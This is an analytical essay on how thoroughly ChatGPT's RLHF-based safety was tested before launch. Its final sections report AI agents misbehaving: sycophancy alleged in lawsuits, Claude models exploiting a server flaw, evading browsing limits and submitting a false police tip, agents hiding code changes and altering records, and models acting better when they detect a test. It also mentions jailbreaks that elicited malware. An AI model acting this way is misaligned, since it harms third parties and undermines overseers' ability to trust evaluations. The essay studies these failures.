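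Schulman's main safety concern was that the model made things up. But InstructGPT and other language models did that too and were already available, so he thought ChatGPT would be fit to release if it was better than they were. The team's "limited evaluations" suggested that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer, and OpenAI released it. The launch post contains no results from these evaluations.

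The interviews took place after ChatGPT had become famous, and people tend to remember a success as neater than it was. But admitting to "limited evaluations" is unflattering, which makes this part of the account easier to believe.

### A published algorithm with new data

OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The launch post supports this for the algorithm, but the other changes were larger than "slight" suggests:

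| Part of the system | InstructGPT research models | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | GPT-3 | A GPT-3.5 model |
| Demonstrations | Answers to prompts | Conversations in which trainers wrote both sides, mixed with InstructGPT's data in dialogue form |
| Rankings | Several answers to a prompt | Several alternatives to one of the chatbot's messages, picked at random from a conversation |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO, in several rounds |
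| Harmful requests | Labelers put helpfulness first | Raters looked for refusals |
| Filter | Separate from the model | OpenAI's Moderation API, which warned about or blocked some content |

Other laboratories had already tried much of what was new in ChatGPT's safety methods. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had trained a conversational assistant to refuse harmful requests. Jan Leike of OpenAI told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that ChatGPT should make clear that it is an AI system, and should not take on an identity or claim abilities it doesn't have. DeepMind had already written similar rules for Sparrow.

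RLHF teaches a model whatever the raters reward. The same method produced an InstructGPT that explained how to rob a grocery store and, with different judgements from raters, a ChatGPT that usually refused such requests. Tests of RLHF with the first set of judgements therefore reveal little about how safe a model trained on the second will be. OpenAI's launch post doesn't give the size of the new dataset or the raters' instructions, and it includes no experiment comparing ChatGPT with and without the new data.

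The InstructGPT researchers had predicted that their ranking method could teach a model to refuse requests, and Anthropic had since shown that it could. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. It had less evidence of how often ChatGPT would refuse by mistake, or how easily a user could persuade it to comply.

The raters also taught ChatGPT things nobody had planned. Leike said no one had explicitly put in the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI", but raters ranked answers containing it highly. OpenAI's launch post lists overuse of the phrase as a flaw. Agarwal said the raters had a list of criteria, such as truthfulness, but also began to favour whatever they considered good practice.

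Agarwal said that ChatGPT "automatically learned" to refuse from its training on human preferences. She probably meant that OpenAI had no separate training stage for refusals. She can't have meant that nobody asked for them, since Leike said the model had to refuse and the launch post mentions efforts to make it do so.

OpenAI also left out a safety method that it had already tested. Schulman, who had worked on WebGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chatbot began as a conversational successor to WebGPT and could browse the web for part of its development. The team later put less emphasis on browsing because the model knew so much without it. OpenAI therefore launched ChatGPT without the sources that WebGPT's raters had used to check its claims, even though made-up facts were Schulman's biggest concern.

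### Two days of RLHF or ten months of human feedback

If "trained that way" means RLHF in the strict sense, the second premise is false, because the first model trained with strict RLHF that OpenAI is known to have offered customers, text-davinci-003, came out two days before ChatGPT.

The claim that ChatGPT's safety methods were already proven in use is stronger if those methods include any training on human judgements. By November 2022, customers had been using FeedME models for ten months, and people had approved every answer those models learned to imitate. Some researchers count this method as a kind of reinforcement learning if a developer repeatedly has the model write answers, has people rate them, and trains the model on the best ones.

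Whether that is fair depends on how the ratings work. If labelers give a 7 to every answer that is good enough, the model learns to write a typical 7, and training doesn't improve it beyond that. But if better answers are always more likely to earn a 7, each round shifts the model towards the best ones, much as RLHF does. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about its ratings to show which is closer to what happened.

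Even on the generous reading, FeedME could not have exposed every weakness of RLHF, because it does not use a reward model. In its launch post, OpenAI blamed ChatGPT's wordiness and stock phrases partly on raters who preferred longer answers, a bias that could affect either method, and partly on over-optimisation, which means training too hard against a reward model. OpenAI therefore could not have learned from its ten months of experience with FeedME how customers would react to over-optimised answers.

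OpenAI's staff tended to blur this distinction when they explained why so little seemed new. Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year, but this was a point about the models' capabilities, not about how OpenAI had made them safe. Heaven's article also describes the InstructGPT release of January 2022 as a version of GPT-3.5, but OpenAI built that model on GPT-3. The GPT-3.5 model that ordinary customers had already used was text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, so Agarwal was relying mostly on that model's record when she called GPT-3.5 safe enough.

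"Wide use" is also relative, since ChatGPT gained more direct users in its first week than OpenAI's platform had developers a year earlier.

### From reviewed customers to a free website

The best argument that earlier use tested safety is that it lasted more than two years and involved real misuse. OpenAI had caught hundreds of people abusing GPT-3, many in ways it hadn't foreseen. Meta had let any American adult talk to BlenderBot 3, and a large minority of users had tried to provoke it. This use was far more varied than any laboratory test from the period.

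But OpenAI's customers had used its models under limits that ChatGPT removed. Before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI reviewed developers' products, and people using those products were usually limited to the task the developer had chosen. Google's demonstrations of LaMDA were narrower still. ChatGPT was free, took questions on any subject and was available directly from OpenAI. BlenderBot 3 was the closest precedent for this kind of access, but it was a different model with different training.

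OpenAI tried to make up for this with its own tests. Leike told Heaven that everybody at the company tried to break ChatGPT, that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users gave feedback through an early-access programme. The testers found unwanted outputs, though according to Agarwal GPT-3.5 produced all the same kinds.

A small group can miss a lot, however skilled its members are. Suppose one person in 10,000 would discover a particular way round the safeguards. The chance that none of 40 testers finds it is

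$$(1-0.0001)^{40} \approx 0.996$$

or 99.6%. Among a million users, about 100 would find it. Only one of them has to post it online for everyone else to have it too. Expert testers are much better at this than the average user, so the real odds were not as bad, but they had weeks or months and the public has had years.

After the launch, users got ChatGPT to write malware for stealing credit card numbers and songs about God's love for rapist priests. Agarwal said it was "quite easy" to write prompts that got past the refusals, but she also said users had to resort to convoluted methods, so the jailbreaks were no great surprise. Leike agreed that OpenAI had known jailbreaking was possible. Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics. BlenderBot 3's users had probed its politics three months earlier, but Meta didn't publish its analysis of their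 conversations until 2023.

OpenAI then started using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. It had also invited users to report harmful outputs, with a prize of up to $500 in API credits, and said it was particularly interested in harms that could occur when users weren't trying to cause them. This was a sensible way to learn, but it also showed that OpenAI still had a lot to find out. Leike acknowledged this, saying it was very difficult to anticipate the real safety problems before deployment.

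### Which results were good

Many measures had improved by November 2022, but mostly in the laboratory:

| Measure | Laboratory results before ChatGPT | Published results from ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people liked the answers | Large improvement | OpenAI's developers preferred InstructGPT models to GPT-3 |
| Invented facts | Fewer, but still common | No comparison of models with and without the training |
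| Toxic text | InstructGPT improved only when told to be respectful | No such comparison |
| Bias | No improvement for InstructGPT, some results worse for Sparrow | No such comparison |
| Refusing harmful requests | Anthropic's and DeepMind's assistants improved | None for a model trained with RLHF |
| Resisting hostile users | Sparrow improved, evidence for Anthropic's models was mixed | BlenderBot 3 did worse with hostile users than with others |

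The clearest success in actual use was popularity, which doesn't measure safety. ChatGPT differed most from InstructGPT in its refusals and its resistance to hostile users, and the encouraging results in those areas came from assistants that only staff and paid raters had used.

In its launch post, OpenAI treated ChatGPT's false answers as an unsolved problem and gave three reasons they were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. And demonstrations can mislead a model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but people write demonstrations from their own knowledge.

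For example, suppose a trainer knows where an obscure poet was born and writes down the town. If that fact wasn't in the model's earlier training data, the model can't learn to recall it from the demonstration, but it may learn to answer such questions by confidently naming a town. If the trainer doesn't know and writes "I'm not sure", a model that could have answered correctly may learn not to.

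The launch post shows one improvement over InstructGPT. Asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then answered hypothetically. OpenAI chose this example, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would catch a false premise.

Schulman's reply would be that perfection is the wrong standard. He told Heaven that a developer can't wait until a system is perfect, and that ChatGPT only had to be better than what people could already use. This is reasonable if the new model simply replaces the old one. It is less so if the new model brings in far more people, because the total amount of harm also depends on use:

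$$\text{harmful replies} = \text{all replies} \times \text{share that are harmful}$$

A model can be safer per reply than its predecessor and still do more harm in total if people use it much more. In a hypothetical example, a model that writes 100,000 replies a day, of which one in 1,000 is harmful, writes 100 harmful replies a day. A successor that is half as likely to write a harmful reply but gets 100 times as much use would write 5,000. OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not predicting ChatGPT's popularity, which surprised everyone who worked on it.

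OpenAI had decent grounds to think that ChatGPT would probably handle a given request at least as safely as text-davinci-002 did. But it had no evidence from earlier use that ChatGPT's refusals would hold up when the general public used it, because no earlier release had combined the same kind of training with the same public access.

### How much of the success was due to RLHF

Two months after the launch, people who worried about advanced AI began arguing over whether RLHF had caused ChatGPT's success. Paul Christiano had helped develop the method at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. In January 2023 he defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

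One critic was baffled to read this just after ChatGPT had become popular. The critic thought RLHF was roughly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which the critic estimated at around $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

Christiano disagreed about the cause. He considered the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest, and thought three other things mattered more:

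- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the person using it, whereas the earlier models were meant for developers.
- Anyone could try it easily.
- Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was.

He expected that supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect. The critic replied that RLHF gives developers finer control, especially over controversial remarks, the main problem with earlier attempts.

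Another commenter suggested that both could be partly right, because RLHF might do little to improve good answers but make bad ones much rarer. Companies worry about embarrassing replies when they decide whether to launch a product, so such a method could still matter a great deal to them.

Users' impressions didn't settle why ChatGPT succeeded. One user attributed the excitement mainly to its free, convenient chat page. Another had found conversations with text-davinci-002 unimpressive and noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that it was much better. Either RLHF or new conversational data could explain that improvement, because ChatGPT had both.

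The critic also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which soon became known for hostile replies. He pointed to a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and saw its behaviour as proof that imitation wasn't good enough. Someone else in the discussion replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which had not been through RLHF, did not. Bing was not a clean test of RLHF, because the training method was only a guess, the chatbot also read web pages where users could plant text, and OpenAI told Heaven that it ran on a "next-generation" model customised for search.

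Christiano and his critic disagreed less about ChatGPT's effect on AI spending than it first appeared. The critic was counting all spending on AI, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, and Christiano readily accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2% to 5% to a total that large.

Schulman's later account mostly supports Christiano's view. He told Patel that an outsider who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. The outsider would have needed people to edit the model's own answers over several rounds, because a model has trouble matching text written entirely by humans. Schulman also thought text-davinci-003 with a chat page would have been decently close to ChatGPT, although it was worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. That model also had RLHF, so something else must explain ChatGPT's advantage in those two areas.

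Schulman credited the conversational format. He said that asking labelers to judge whether a model had continued a text "in a nice or helpful way" confused both them and the model. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the model learned a more consistent character from their judgements of conversations. Fedus likewise said the conversational data had a big positive effect. These statements are not experimental evidence, and OpenAI never published a version of ChatGPT trained on the same conversations without RLHF.

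Whichever side was right, this dispute makes it harder to call ChatGPT's methods proven. If Christiano was right that imitation would have done nearly as well as RLHF, the ten-month record of the FeedME models is quite relevant to ChatGPT, but RLHF contributed little to its safety. That record is a poor guide to what ChatGPT would do if the critic was right that RLHF made a large difference.

### Early warnings and later events

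The researchers who built the early systems also listed dangers they hadn't measured. Some of those lists have aged better than the test results.

Google's LaMDA researchers warned in 2022 that judging one reply at a time would miss a user's gradual dependence on a chatbot. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced their delusions, gave them dangerous medical advice and helped them plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). If the allegations are true, much of the harm came from trust that grew over many exchanges, and a rater shown one friendly early reply would have found nothing wrong with it.

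No court has ruled on these allegations. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, also point out that the states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and use large identical passages, so the eight complaints shouldn't count as eight independent findings. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take a break, are better than many competitors'. Break reminders respond to how long someone has been talking, which none of the 2022 safety scores accounted for.

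In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT researchers raised a different danger, that later models might be able to fill in web forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models doing this and more on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

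Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't mention forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam.

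The WebGPT researchers were right that web access would cause trouble, but they had worried that reinforcement learning would be the cause. In Philadelphia, the model seems to have been carrying out a vague assignment with a gap in its rules. The researchers' call for stronger proof of safety before allowing web access still applied. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

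### Failures that no early test looked for

In nearly all the tests before ChatGPT, people or software judged what a model had written. WebGPT could act, but only through a handful of commands. Current models can edit files, run programs and work for hours on someone's behalf, so they can fail in ways that rating their answers would not reveal.

Anthropic has collected case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person who was standing in for someone else. In each case the final message to the user might look helpful and harmless. A tester would have to compare the message with what the agent had done to find the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed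 to have no internet connection.

The early researchers worried about differences between raters and the public, but they assumed that a model would behave the same way whether or not someone was testing it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes simulations in which one model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Anthropic had seen no such misconduct in actual deployments when it published those results. But if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it, a good score could overstate its safety in use, and adding more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.
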